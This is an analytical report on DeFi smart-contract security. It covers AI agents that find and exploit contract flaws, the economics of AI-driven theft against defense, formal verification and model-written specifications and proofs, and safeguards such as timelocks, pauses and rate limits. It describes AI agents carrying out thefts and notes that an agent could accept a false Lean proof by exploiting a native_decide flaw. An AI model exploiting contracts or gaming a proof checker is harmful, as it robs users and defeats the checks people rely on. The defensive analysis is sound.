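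A serious thief can build such tools once and reuse them on every target, so defenders should expect attacks closer to those in the tests that supply the tools. The March test shows roughly what an inexperienced person with a subscription could have done at the time.

The choice of targets may also account for some of the gap. DeFiHackLabs, the source for both rounds of SCONE-bench, includes a theft only after somebody has reproduced it in code, which favors thefts that are easy to reproduce. Peng and colleagues took their targets from two other archives. With only 12 and 22 thefts in the sets, one set could also be easier than the other by chance.

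Peng and colleagues concluded that carrying out an attack was a separate obstacle from finding the flaw. That was a reasonable conclusion in March, and it gave defenders some comfort, since a thief's agent might find a flaw and still fail to profit from it. After the May result, it is no longer safe to count on that failure against the strongest models.

### How long flaws stay open

Gervais and Zhou also measured how much time defenders had. For 19 of the thefts they studied, they replayed the attack at earlier and earlier points in the blockchain's history to find when it would first have worked. The time from then until the real theft is the attack window. They then simulated a defender who starts looking some time after the window opens, and calculated how often the defender's agent would finish before the theft.

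According to the abstract, the chance of success falls from 86–89 percent with immediate detection to 6–21 percent after a week's delay, but the two ranges measure different things. The first is the chance that the window is long enough for the agent to finish running. The second also accounts for how often the agent fails to find a working attack. Dividing the published figures by each model's success rate separates the two.

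| Delay before the search starts | Windows still long enough | Chance that o3-pro succeeds in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86–89% | 46.5% |
| 1 hour | about 83% | 45.3% |
| 6 hours | about 72% | 38.1% |
| 12 hours | about 56% | 30.0% |
| 1 day | about 50% | 27.0% |
| 3 days | about 44% | 24.0% |
| 7 days | about 39% | 21.0% |

A week's delay therefore loses the defender a little over half of the possible successes, a much smaller drop than the abstract suggests. The text says that half the windows were longer than 24 days, but this looks like a slip, because at least half would then still be open after seven days, and the table shows fewer. The figures fit 24 hours instead, so half of these flaws lasted about a day or less.

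This sample is small and biased, because it includes only flaws that somebody exploited and leaves out those no thief has found yet, whose windows are still open. Several of the thefts involved obscure tokens worth a few thousand dollars. The flaws at GMX and Truebit lasted about three and five years. The thefts date from 2021 to early 2025, when thieves had much weaker models or none.

The amount of money in a contract does not reliably predict how long defenders have before a theft. Xiao and colleagues compared 48 contracts exploited since January 2025 and found almost no correlation between the time from deployment to theft and the amount taken. One of the contracts lost $9.6 million about two and a half hours after deployment, too soon for any review begun after deployment to prevent the theft.

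### The economics of attack and defense

Gervais and Zhou argue that a thief can afford to search for much smaller flaws than a defender can. Suppose both use the same tool, each scan costs *c*, a share *ρ* of contracts has an exploitable flaw worth *V*, and each side has an even chance of finding it first. The thief takes everything, while the defender collects a bounty equal to a fraction *b* of the value. Then the expected profits per scan are:

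thief: *ρV*/2 − *c*

defender: *bρV*/2 − *c*

They assume that scanning a contract costs $3, that 0.1 percent of contracts are flawed, and that the bounty is 10 percent of the flaw's value. A thousand scans then cost $3,000 and find one flaw on average, which each side has a 50 percent chance of reaching first. The thief breaks even if the flaw is worth $6,000, but the defender needs it to be worth $60,000. A successful thief can also pay for ten times as many further scans as a successful defender, so the thief's advantage could grow.

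The assumed share of flawed contracts is reasonable, since Xiao and colleagues found flaws in 2 of 2,849 contracts, or 0.07 percent. The assumed cost is slightly low, because an average run of o3-pro cost $3.59, but raising it would move both thresholds and leave the tenfold gap between them unchanged. The gap comes entirely from the 10 percent bounty. It may be wider for contracts worth more than $200,000, because Immunefi's median payout for a critical bug is $20,000, which is less than 10 percent of their value.

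The model favors the thief in some ways. It leaves out that real thieves have to launder the money, may see it frozen and risk prison, and it assumes that a scan always finds the flaw if there is one. But it also favors the defender by leaving out the need to pay people to check reports and to persuade a project to act on them. A thief doesn't need anyone to check a report, because he can test the attack on a private copy of the blockchain and see whether it makes money.

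The most important assumption is that the defender is an outsider working for bounties. A contract's owner stands to lose the full value and can scan before deployment, when thieves can't yet attack. With the same figures and a scan that always works, an owner breaks even on a contract holding $3,000, half the thief's threshold. The thief's economic advantage therefore applies mainly to contracts that their owners have abandoned or never checked, which outside defenders have little reason to search.

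### Whether AI is behind the thefts of 2026

Immunefi's chief executive and TRM Labs have blamed AI for the rise in thefts in 2026 and for shortening the useful life of an audit. Most of the additional hacks in TRM's count were small contract exploits. Automated search would produce that pattern because, at a dollar or two per contract, it can profitably check targets that no skilled person would bother with.

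But the growth in targets and the better tracing that TRM also reports would produce it too. TRM's categories do not record whether a thief used a model. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the claim, because Immunefi runs bug bounties and TRM sells tracing and monitoring.

There is better evidence that attackers in general use AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database covering all kinds of targets, lists 80 attacks from 2025, and 177 from 2026 up to November 17, in which somebody reported or credibly suspected the use of AI. The AI did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 attacks and 79 of the 2026 ones. The database lists 289 attacks since 2023 and rates 146 of them as confirmed. The AI ran the attack on its own in only 25 of the 289.

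According to its own description, the database counts published reports, which reflect what people noticed and wrote up. Companies and journalists now look much harder for AI in attacks than they did in 2024. The totals also cannot show what share of contract thefts involved a model, because a thief who works alone and anonymously leaves little evidence except the transactions, which look the same whether a person or a model wrote the code.

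A model's ability to reproduce a theft also doesn't prove that the thief used a model. Only two of the Anthropic models that Cheng and colleagues tested could reproduce the Truebit theft. If the thief had access to neither, they must have had another tool or considerable skill. AI probably contributed to some of the thefts of 2026, but nobody has published evidence of how many.

### The useful life of an audit

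An audit can go out of date because developers change the code, as they did at GMX, or because attackers get better while the code stays the same. AI matters mainly in the second case. Better attackers don't undo the fixes made after an audit, but they weaken its assurance about the flaws it missed, which rests partly on how hard those flaws are to find and exploit.

In 2021, Balancer's auditors could not tell whether a rounding error in its code was exploitable. Judgments like this go out of date fastest when exploits become easier to attempt. An AI agent can work for hours on a tiny error that a person would dismiss, and repeat the search on every copy of the code.

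No one has measured how quickly the assurance declines. Immunefi's figures offer some evidence against a sudden change, since the share of its programs that disclose a high or critical bug each year has barely moved. But that measure is crude, because it counts a program with ten serious bugs the same as a program with one, and because thieves do not report the bugs they find.

A proper test would follow audited contracts whose code had not changed, including those that were never robbed, and compare the yearly risk of theft before and after the stronger models appeared. The ledger records the deployments, balances and thefts, so most of the work would be matching each audit report to the exact code it covered.

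Owners can recheck their own contracts without waiting for that study. At the price Dedaub paid for a single prompt, running each new leading model on old code costs almost nothing compared with the original audit. Agents still miss serious bugs, so a clean scan is weak reassurance. If a scan finds a flaw in a live contract, the owner has a head start of unknown length on attackers, which helps only if the owner can still change the code, pause the contract or move the money.

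## Formal verification: what a proof covers and what it leaves out

Formal verification can give a stronger result than a clean audit or scan, which shows only that the reviewer or tool found nothing. For example, a proof that balances always add up to the total supply holds for every amount, account and order of transactions, including those nobody thought to test. But the proof doesn't cover properties missing from the specification.

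### How a tool proves a rule

Someone first writes a rule for the contract in a formal language. A tool then translates the contract and the rule into one logical formula that has a solution only if some combination of inputs and stored values breaks the rule. A program called a solver searches for a solution. If it shows that none exists, the tool has proved the rule. If it finds one, that solution is a counterexample, a concrete case in which the contract breaks the rule.

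The solver can also run out of time. *Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols* (Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues), a slide deck from the verification company Certora, describes this as a particular problem for exchanges, whose pricing formulas are hard for solvers. Engineers can replace a difficult function with a short summary of its behavior, such as "a higher input always gives a higher price". With this approach, one rule that had timed out took 36 minutes to prove. The proof applies to the real code only if the real function fits the summary, which the engineers have to prove separately.

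An invariant has to hold after any number of calls, so proving it requires induction. In *When Invariants Aren't*, Barry and Kirstein explain how Certora's Prover does this. The tool first proves that the invariant holds right after deployment. Then, for each function, it assumes that the invariant held before the call and proves that it still holds afterward. If every step succeeds, no sequence of calls can break the invariant. The method can raise false alarms because the solver may start from a state that the contract can never reach. A person therefore has to check each counterexample.

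Some tools check only a limited number of steps. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports that the Prover follows loops only up to a set number of rounds. If the limit is three and a contract loops through a list to pay everyone on it, the check does not cover a list of four people. An unbounded proof uses induction on the loop to cover a list of any length. Developers can write such a proof in a proof assistant like Lean, where a person or an AI model supplies the argument and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

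Random testing, or fuzzing, needs no translation into logic and finds many bugs with little effort. But even a million successful runs don't show how the code behaves on untested inputs.

| Method | Cases covered | What a failure produces |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | The inputs that the tool happened to try | An input that breaks the rule |
| Bounded check | All inputs, up to a set number of loop rounds | A counterexample, possibly from an unreachable state |
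| Unbounded proof | All inputs and any number of rounds | A counterexample, or a proof that nobody manages to finish |

### A token with a valid proof and no value

Sagiv and colleagues describe a token whose transfer function reads both balances before writing either. Suppose an owner of 10 tokens sends 4 to themselves.

| Step | Reads both balances first | Updates one balance at a time |
|---|---|---|
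| Read the sender's balance | 10 | 10 |
| Read the recipient's balance | 10 | Not yet |
| Write the sender's new balance | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Read the recipient's balance | Already done | 6 |
| Write the recipient's new balance | 10 + 4 = 14 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

In the flawed version, the owner ends with 14 tokens. They can double their balance with every transfer by sending all of it, and after 20 such transfers they have more than 10 million tokens.

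The flawed function passes an ordinary test, which sends tokens from one account to another. A random test finds the flaw only if it picks the same account as sender and recipient. That will happen soon if the test uses five accounts, but practically never if it draws from all possible addresses.

A prover checks every pair of accounts, including an account paired with itself. Let *S* be the sum of all balances and *T* the total supply. The invariant is *S* = *T*, and transferring an amount *a* leaves *T* unchanged.

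two different accounts: *S* − *a* + *a* = *S*

same account, flawed code: *S* + *a*

same account, corrected code: *S* − *a* + *a* = *S*

The flawed code breaks the invariant, and the solver returns the self-transfer as a counterexample. It finds none for the corrected code.

Now suppose the corrected contract also has a function that anyone can call to mint, or create, new tokens. The function adds *a* to somebody's balance and to the total supply. If *S* = *T* before the call, then *S* + *a* = *T* + *a* afterward. The proof therefore succeeds and is correct, but a stranger can still create a trillion tokens and sell them until the token is worthless.

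The specification also needs a rule that only the official minter can increase the supply. Even with this rule, if anyone can call the function that appoints the minter, a stranger can appoint themselves and then mint tokens without breaking either rule.

The corrected function on Certora's slides has a similar gap. It takes the sender's address as an input and, as printed, never checks who is calling, so anyone could take another person's tokens. The slides simplify the code to explain one idea, but the proof of the invariant would also succeed on a live contract with this gap.

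### What verification has found

Ethereum's deposit contract collects the ether that people lock up to help run the network. While trying to prove the contract correct, engineers at the company Runtime Verification found a bug they had missed when reading the code. Runtime Verification's *Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Contract (Part I)* says the proof work "forced" them to find it. The engineers then verified the bytecode too and found several bugs in the compiler, according to Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou.

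At MakerDAO, a prover overturned a belief that developers had held for about four years. MakerDAO's contracts issue DAI, a token that is meant to be worth one dollar and is backed by loans. The project's best-known invariant, the "Fundamental Equation of DAI", requires that

all DAI = all borrowers' debt + unbacked debt

Developers had relied on it since at least 2018 and thought it mathematically provable. In 2022 the Prover returned a counterexample.

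For each type of collateral, the contract stores a base amount of debt and a rate that grows with interest. The debt is the product of the two, so the contract does not have to update every loan whenever interest accrues. At 5 percent a year for two years, the rate is 1.05² = 1.1025, so a base amount of 100 represents a debt of 110.25 DAI. The function init sets up a new type of collateral by giving it a rate of 1. It treats a type as new if its rate is zero, but another function, fold, can return the rate of an old type to zero.

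| Step | Base amount | Rate | Borrowers' debt | DAI on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans in normal use | 100 | 1.1025 | 110.25 | 110.25 |
| fold returns the rate to zero | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| init treats the type as new | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

After the last step, borrowers owe 100 DAI that do not exist. No money was at risk, because only MakerDAO's voters and trusted contracts can call the two functions.

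Part of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the equation in a form that a machine could check. Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) reports that Echidna, the firm's random-testing tool, found a counterexample to the same equation in less than a minute on an ordinary computer. The contract was small and the equation was already known to be false, so the result does not show that random testing usually does as well. But a team that has written down its invariants can try random testing first, since it can take little time or computing power.

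Certora has done much of its work for large lending protocols. Volunteers wrote 275 rules for the token of the lending protocol Aave, and 240 passed a professional review, according to Certora's *Formal Verification Report AAVE Token V3*. Certora's Prover also found some issues in the code. At Compound, another lender, the Prover found a problem in how liquidations were handled.

The lender Euler suffered an exploit in 2023 and then rebuilt its protocol. Certora proved that accounts in the new version always stay healthy, meaning their collateral covers their loans. A representative of Euler said this approach would have prevented the earlier exploit. That is plausible, but it is much easier to identify which property needed to be proved after a theft than before one.

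Lists of findings do not show whether verified contracts lose less money, and they do not always identify which findings came from formal verification. For example, Certora reports 44 findings in an OpenZeppelin library, but they come from an audit and formal verification combined.

### Losses that a proof did not prevent

Balancer is the clearest case of a theft from contracts with formal proofs, and the failure was in the specification. Certora's solvency proofs left out rounding and showed only that users' shares never added up to more than the recorded total and that nobody could create shares without adding assets to the pool. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) says that a rule against any user's action lowering the value of a share would have exposed the flaw. Certora had also replaced some of the pool's mathematics with simpler versions, which it now warns can hide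 small rounding errors.

In April 2026, thieves robbed KelpDAO by breaking an assumption its contract relied on. The contract released tokens on Ethereum when an outside verifier confirmed a message from another blockchain, and the settings required only one verifier, which the thieves had compromised. According to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026), the contract "did exactly what it was designed to do".

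The article describes KelpDAO's contracts as audited, not formally verified. But a proof would probably have succeeded, because its writers would have had to assume something about the verifier, and the obvious assumption is that it is honest. Runtime Verification, which sells formal modeling, recommends treating such a verifier as part of the system and working out what happens if it fails. Doing this for KelpDAO would have shown that one forged message could release everything the contract held.

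The compiler can also introduce errors that are not in the source code. Vyper, a programming language for Ethereum contracts, has a built-in lock against reentrancy. A programmer can put the same named lock on several functions, so that none can start while another is running. In July 2021 a new version of the compiler began giving every function its own lock record, even when several functions used the same lock name.

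| | Working compiler | Faulty compiler |
|---|---|---|
| A withdrawal starts | The shared record changes to "busy" | The withdrawal function's own record changes to "busy" |
| The withdrawal sends money to the attacker's contract | The record still shows "busy" | That record still shows "busy" |
| The attacker's contract calls a second function | The function reads "busy" and refuses | The function reads its own record, finds it free and runs |

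The source code of the affected contracts was correct, so a reviewer would have found no error in it. A proof about the source would have included the assumption that the lock worked.

Vyper's developers explain in their post-mortem that they had no test in which the second call went to a different function. They fixed the compiler with two changes in November 2021, but described the problem in one of them as wasted storage space. They did not realize that live contracts were in danger, so they did not warn the projects that used the three faulty versions. On July 30, 2023, attackers exploited the flaw in several pools on the exchange Curve. According to Behnke, they took about $70 million, and rescues by friendly hackers reduced the loss to about $52 million.

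The post-mortem does not describe the pools as formally verified, so no proof is known to have failed. A proof about the bytecode could have caught the flaw if its specification had ruled out the second call. Certora's Prover works on bytecode partly for this reason. Even then, a saboteur or a build mistake can put code on the blockchain that differs from the verified code. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* recommends tying each proof to a digital fingerprint of the exact program it covers, so that anyone can check whether the deployed program matches.

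An experiment unrelated to blockchains looked for bugs both in code that a proof covered and in the software around it. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. In April 2026, a programmer had a Claude agent test the library with more than 105 million random runs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports no memory errors in the verified code. Outside that code, the agent found one bug in a part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and another in the software that runs every Lean program.

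That is a good result for the verified code, and it matches experience elsewhere. Nethermind cites Cryspen, a company that maintains verified cryptographic software and found over several years that its bugs were in the specifications or in unverified code around the proofs.

### Specifications and proofs written by models

Writing rules takes skill and time, so researchers have tried to get models to do it. *PropertyGPT* (2024) starts from rules that people wrote for existing contracts. Given a new contract, the system finds similar code in its collection and has a model adapt the matching rule. A compiler checks the rule's grammar and returns any errors to the model for correction. A prover then checks the contract against the rule. The compiler cannot detect that a well-formed rule is irrelevant, and the old rules help least with the parts of a contract that are new.

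In November 2025, Certora (2025) announced AI Composer, an open-source platform that builds the Prover into code generation. According to Leybovich, in *Certora Launches the First Safe AI Coding Platform for Smart Contracts*, the platform checks each piece of code the model writes against safety rules before the code runs. This should catch many mistakes earlier than a check at the end would, but it can only assure the safety properties that the rules cover. Sagiv and Toman, in *Harnessing LLMs to generate secure code*, present a method that derives a verified contract from an informal description, and they still include an audit of both the formal specification and the code.

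A model can also be asked directly whether a contract satisfies a given property. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu, 2025) studies whether models can judge this. A correct "yes" is useful, but it is not a proof. A "no" is easier to check, because the model can supply a counterexample. In *Neuroforger* (2026), a model builds counterexamples and a tool certifies them, so nobody has to trust the model.

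The strongest results come from Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, who built a system in Lean called EquiVM. AI agents used it to prove that the bytecode matches a readable specification for all 35 real contracts the researchers tried. The table covers the nine most demanding, which include core contracts of the lenders Morpho and Compound and the exchange Uniswap.

| Measure | Result for nine contracts |
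|---|---|
| Source code | 8,229 lines |
| Specifications | 9,131 lines |
| Proofs | about 944,000 lines |
| Agent's working time per proof | 6 to 35 hours |
| Proofs completed from the first prompt alone | 4 |
| Most human prompts needed for one proof | 6 |
| Time for Lean to check a finished proof | 4 to 46 minutes |

The agents ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two subscriptions at $200 a month each. The whole evaluation fit within one month, so the subscriptions came to $400, though that may not cover the full cost of the computing. Experts would have taken a very long time to produce the same proofs. Part of the human effort went into restarting work that OpenAI's safety filters had wrongly flagged as hacking.

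Lean checked each proof, so nobody had to trust the agents' reasoning. The specifications needed other checks. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou report between 1,325 and 4,025 random tests for each of seven contracts, comparing the specification's results with the bytecode's. An agent then compared the specification and the bytecode part by part. Most of the errors found concerned the order of operations, such as a specification performing a check earlier than the bytecode did.

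The part-by-part comparison also exposed a known bug in the Solidity compiler that the random tests had missed. The bug affected two of the nine contracts and could leave old data in place when a contract tried to replace it. The researchers recompiled both contracts with a corrected version before proving them, so those proofs do not cover the versions in use. Only five of the nine proofs apply to bytecode that matches a live contract.

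Updating a proof takes much less time than producing it. After each of several source changes, the agents repaired the proof for the Safe wallet in under two hours, compared with 18 hours for the original. A team could therefore have time to update the proof for every patch, including small ones like the change that introduced the flaw at GMX. Switching to a different compilation method took 11 hours and 14 prompts.

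### What the agents proved

These proofs establish only that a contract does what its specification describes. A program drafts each Solidity contract's specification from the contract's own source code, and the agents correct the draft where it disagrees with the bytecode. If the source rounds in the wrong direction, the specification will too, and the proof will still succeed.

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou want auditors to be able to read the specification and know that the bytecode matches it, which would remove the danger of a compiler flaw like Vyper's. They do not present the proofs as a guarantee of safety. To rule out a business-logic flaw, somebody must also state the right property and prove it about the specification. They demonstrate this on a simple token by proving that balances add up to the total supply, but a token that anyone can mint would also satisfy that property.

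The proofs don't cover transactions that run out of gas, the fee that limits how much computing a transaction can do. They also depend on a mathematical model of Ethereum's virtual machine. Two agents got stuck because this model returned nothing when a program read a long stretch of memory. That error blocked the proof of a true statement, but a different error in the model could let an agent prove a false one.

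The proofs also depend on Lean working correctly. EquiVM often uses a shortcut called native_decide, which runs a calculation as ordinary compiled code and accepts the answer without having Lean's kernel check it. In September 2026, Trail of Bits found a case in which the compiled code gave the wrong answer. Lean's definitions implied that a piece of text was empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean would accept a proof of anything based on that contradiction. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) uses the contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines.

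Lean's developers fixed the flaw within five days, and nothing suggests that EquiVM's proofs relied on it. But an agent that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted might find such a flaw by accident. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, so a reviewer can at least see where the shortcut appears. Lean (2026) also lists several independent kernels that can recheck proofs. These kernels help less with native_decide, because they also take its answer as an assumption.

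Trail of Bits chose Fermat's Last Theorem because Anthropic had recently completed a genuine computer-checked proof of it, 13 million lines long. Proofs of that size show that models can now produce very long formal arguments. But Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line that mathematicians have understood the same way for centuries, while a new lending contract has no such statement until its developers write one. *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (Hirai, 2026) raises the same problem and recommends programming languages simple enough to define fully in a few pages, so that more people can compare what a tool has proved with what they know.

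### When one model writes the code, the specification and the proof

Suppose a developer asks a model for a voting contract in which "deposits stay locked for 30 days", meaning 30 days from each deposit. The model instead counts the 30 days from the contract's launch. It writes code that blocks withdrawals during that period, a specification that forbids them during the same period, and a valid proof that the code meets the specification. From day 31, anyone can borrow tokens, deposit them, vote and withdraw immediately, which the lock was supposed to prevent. No tool reports an error, because the code and the specification contain the same mistake.

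*VerusEval* (2026), which studies model-written specifications for Rust programs, states that "nothing checks the contract against the intended behavior", where "contract" means a function's specification. Comparing a model's rules with expert-written ones would help, but a new project has no expert-written rules. How to tell whether generated rules are comprehensive is a research question in *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (2025).

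The simplest safeguard is a test for empty rules. A rule about what must be true after a successful call holds automatically if the call can never succeed. Certora's Prover warns about such rules, so the engineers in the MakerDAO work had to exclude a function that always fails. VerusEval includes a similar test that needs no expert-written answer for comparison. These tests would not catch the rule about the first 30 days, because it is not empty.

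Engineers can also break the code on purpose and check whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification has a gap. Solana Compass' *Certora* describes Gambit, a Certora tool that makes such changes automatically. The table applies this test to the token described earlier, whose specification has two rules.

| Deliberate error | Balances add up to the supply | Only the minter can raise the supply |
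|---|---|---|
| A transfer reads both balances before writing | Broken | Holds |
| Minting does not update the total supply | Broken | Holds |
| Minting does not check who is calling | Holds | Broken |
| A transfer does not check who owns the tokens | Holds | Holds |

Both rules still hold with the last error in the code, so the specification needs a third rule about who can move tokens. The method works well for finding missing rules of this kind but does little to reveal a wrong rule. If engineers delete the check for the first 30 days from the voting contract, the code violates the model's rule, as it should, and the specification appears sound. Sagiv and colleagues say that deliberate errors help with the difficulty of writing specifications, but they give no figures for how many gaps the method finds.

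Concrete examples can expose a wrong rule. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou mention LeetProof, a system that tests a specification on examples before any model writes the code. For the voting contract, one example with a deposit on day 31 and a withdrawal on day 32 would be enough. But a person has to supply the expected result, because a model that misinterpreted the request would predict that the withdrawal succeeds.

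Of these safeguards, only human review of the specification directly compares the rules with what the developers wanted. Reviewers can skip the proof. A post by zkSecurity describes 20 lines of "cryptic code" that serve only to get Lean's kernel to accept the proof. Skipping the proofs saves a great deal of work with EquiVM, where the proofs are more than 100 times as long as the source.

The specifications for the nine EquiVM contracts are 11 percent longer than the source code, so reading them in full is at least as much work as an ordinary code review. A short list of invariants is much easier to check, but it covers less. One compromise is to keep the critical part of a system small. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, Ethereum's co-founder regards AI-assisted verification as a major reason for optimism about secure code, and he suggests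 dividing systems into a verified core and less important parts that cannot harm it.

Some evidence suggests that expert review of rules makes a difference. In Certora's work for Aave, 35 of the 275 rules (13 percent) did not pass review. People had written the rules, and the figures do not show how many of the rejected ones were wrong and how many were merely unhelpful. Nobody has published a comparable figure for how often reviewers notice mistaken rules written by a model.

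Developers may also lose a useful exercise when a model writes the specification. Nethermind's engineers describe a project in which, before they attempted any proof, writing down exactly what a pool should do exposed a rounding error and a reentrancy lock so strict that it shut out a legitimate participant under some conditions. A model can find such problems too, as EquiVM's agents did with the compiler bug. But the project's developers were best placed to decide whether the lock should have let that participant in, because the answer depended on the project's purpose.

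## Safeguards after deployment and how often losses are reversed

Victims of a blockchain theft sometimes get money back because the developers kept a way to change or pause the contract, the people who run the blockchain refuse to process the thief's transactions, or the thief returns money after negotiation. But victims got back only about 7 percent of the $4.04 billion stolen in 255 hacks in 2025, according to the *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) by Global Ledger, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Most of the safeguards that make recovery more likely also give somebody power over other people's money.

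### Upgradeable contracts

*USCSA* (2025), a paper on analyzing upgradeable contracts, describes the usual design, which splits a contract in two so that one part can be replaced. Users call a proxy, which holds the money and records and keeps the same address after an upgrade. The proxy looks up the address of a second contract, which contains the rules, and applies those rules to its own records. To upgrade, an administrator deploys a new version of the second contract and gives the proxy its address.

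An upgrade can fix a flaw before a thief finds it, but it can't recover money that has already been stolen. It can also add a new flaw, as GMX's patch did. Whoever holds the administrator's key can replace the contract's code with a version that hands over all its funds. A thief stole this key at PAID Network and then created and destroyed the project's tokens at will, according to *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025).

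Such misuse is common among upgrade failures. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) covers 37 real incidents, and in 14 of them somebody installed malicious code, with losses of $115 million. Researchers have studied storage collisions much more, but only six of the incidents involved one. In a storage collision, new code misreads old records because it expects them in a different place. Users may not know that a contract is upgradeable. Of the 83,085 upgraded contracts in the paper's dataset, only 30 percent followed the technical standards for proxies, so a tool that looks only for standard proxies will miss most of them.

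### The timelock trade-off

A timelock gives people time to inspect a change before it takes effect. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026), a study from the foundation behind the Monad blockchain, covers 72 attacks on bridges, which move assets between blockchains. In seven attacks whose timing is known, the thief first changed something like the bridge's owner or code. The theft followed within an hour in four of them. At a project called DIMO, the theft came 24 seconds after a malicious upgrade, too soon for anyone to respond to an alert.

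Ahmadvand and colleagues recommend a 48-hour delay on upgrades. The delay helps only if someone is watching and can cancel the change. Some timelocks include a role that can skip the delay, so a thief who steals that role's key can skip it too.

The same delay holds up repairs. Moonwell could cut its limits within minutes, but liquidations continued during the five-day wait to correct the price, as Protos reported.

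The timelock probably did less damage there than this suggests, because bots seized most of the collateral before anyone reacted. If they took about 120 cbETH afterward, the lowest estimate from the compensation figures, an instant repair would have saved only a tenth of the total. The faulty change had presumably gone through the same waiting period without anyone finding the error.

One way to ease the trade-off is to let a small group restrict a contract immediately but require a delay before anyone can loosen a limit or replace code. Moonwell's limits partly worked this way. A power to suspend only liquidations would have suited the emergency better, though lenders would then have carried the risk of a real fall in prices.

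### Pauses and who can trigger them

A pause is a switch that disables some or all of a contract's functions. It often also stops honest users from withdrawing their money. Early results were poor. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on DeFi, found that 87 of 183 victims had a pause. Of those, 51 used it within 48 hours, but only one within the first hour.

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied emergency powers more broadly, including freezes and changes to whole blockchains. They identified 601 technical exploits since 2016 in which such a power could in principle have helped. Someone used such a power in 130 of these exploits (22 percent), and those 130 accounted for 78 percent of the losses. For 52 interventions, they verified who acted, how quickly and how successfully. They appear to measure success as the share of the money that the intervention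 saved.

| Who held the power | Cases | Typical time to act | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group of keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A council with a limited mandate | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The last row covers five mixed cases, including recoveries in which somebody had frozen the money before the vote, so it does not show that votes are the best way to stop an attack. Elem and Talmon warn against reading it as a measure of containment.

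A typical response of 30 minutes also seems to contradict the finding that only one victim in 87 paused within an hour. Monitoring has probably improved since 2022, but the two studies also measured different things. Elem and Talmon selected well-documented interventions and timed them from the first credible alert, which excludes the time before anyone noticed the attack. At the Ronin bridge, which lost $625 million in March 2022, nobody noticed for six days.

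Many pauses come too late to save much. Interventions that affected a whole protocol or blockchain saved an average of 40.4 percent of the money, but the median was only 10 percent. Interventions limited to one feature or a few accounts did slightly better, with a median of 25.8 percent, and were a little faster. Targeting an intervention narrowly therefore does not seem to slow it down, though the sample is small.

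The Balancer team's power to pause its pools expired a fixed period after deployment, so that users could be sure nobody could interfere later. By the time of the November 2025 theft, that period had ended for an older group of pools, and nobody could stop the theft from them. The team could still pause a newer group, and did so after the monitoring company Hypernative detected the attack.

Elem and Talmon recommend letting such powers expire only after a milestone like formal verification or a long bug bounty with no critical findings. Balancer might have met even that condition, since Certora had proved some properties of its code and the pools had held money for years before the theft.

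### Caps on what can leave

A cap on deposits limits how much a contract holds, while a rate limit restricts how much can leave in a given period. Ahmadvand and colleagues give the most a thief can take when there is both a rate limit and an emergency stop:

maximum loss = the smaller of *V* and *C* + *r* × *t*

Here *V* is the money at risk, *C* is the amount that can leave immediately, *r* is the rate at which the allowance refills, and *t* is the time until somebody stops the contract. With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, the maximum grows slowly.

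| Time until somebody stops the contract | Maximum loss |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1.04 million |
| 1 day | $2 million |
| 6 days, the delay at Ronin | $7 million |

A tight rate limit makes detection much less urgent. With such a limit, Ronin would have lost about 1 percent of what it actually lost, even with a six-day delay in detection.

Ahmadvand and colleagues replayed all 72 bridge attacks in a model with this limit and a stop after one hour. The losses fell from $3.52 billion to $123 million. This result is hypothetical and assumes that the thief cannot remove the limit. If every attack had cost the maximum of $1.04 million, the total would have been $75 million. The other $48 million probably left by routes that the limit did not cover, such as payments taken directly from users' wallets.

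The model also omits the delay for honest users. Someone withdrawing $5 million under this limit would wait at least four days, and longer if others were withdrawing too. In their rubric for scoring bridges, Ahmadvand and colleagues give the top mark to a looser limit of 5 percent of the backing per day. A bridge holding $300 million could then lose $15 million before the allowance refilled, but most of its users' money would be safe.

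A cap also restrains only the action it counts, which is why Moonwell's new limits did not stop the liquidations.

### Monitoring and rules that block transactions

Monitoring helps only if there is still money to protect when the alert arrives. In October 2024, thieves with stolen keys began attacking the lender Radiant Capital at 15:46 UTC. Radiant's council had paused all the affected markets by 17:40, but the loss was $50 million. A flash-loan attack can finish within a single transaction, so a monitor that detects the completed transaction can protect only the money that remains.

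There seem to be no aggregate figures for the time between the first attack transaction and the full loss, but Global Ledger measures how soon thieves move the stolen money onward. The fastest did so in two seconds, and in about 76 percent of the 2025 hacks, thieves had moved the money before anyone publicly reported the theft.

A newer approach blocks harmful transactions before they take effect. Phylax's Credible Layer lets developers write rules about what must never happen, such as a healthy loan becoming open to liquidation in one transaction. The operator that orders a network's transactions simulates each one and drops any that would break a rule. The network Linea added this system in January 2026.

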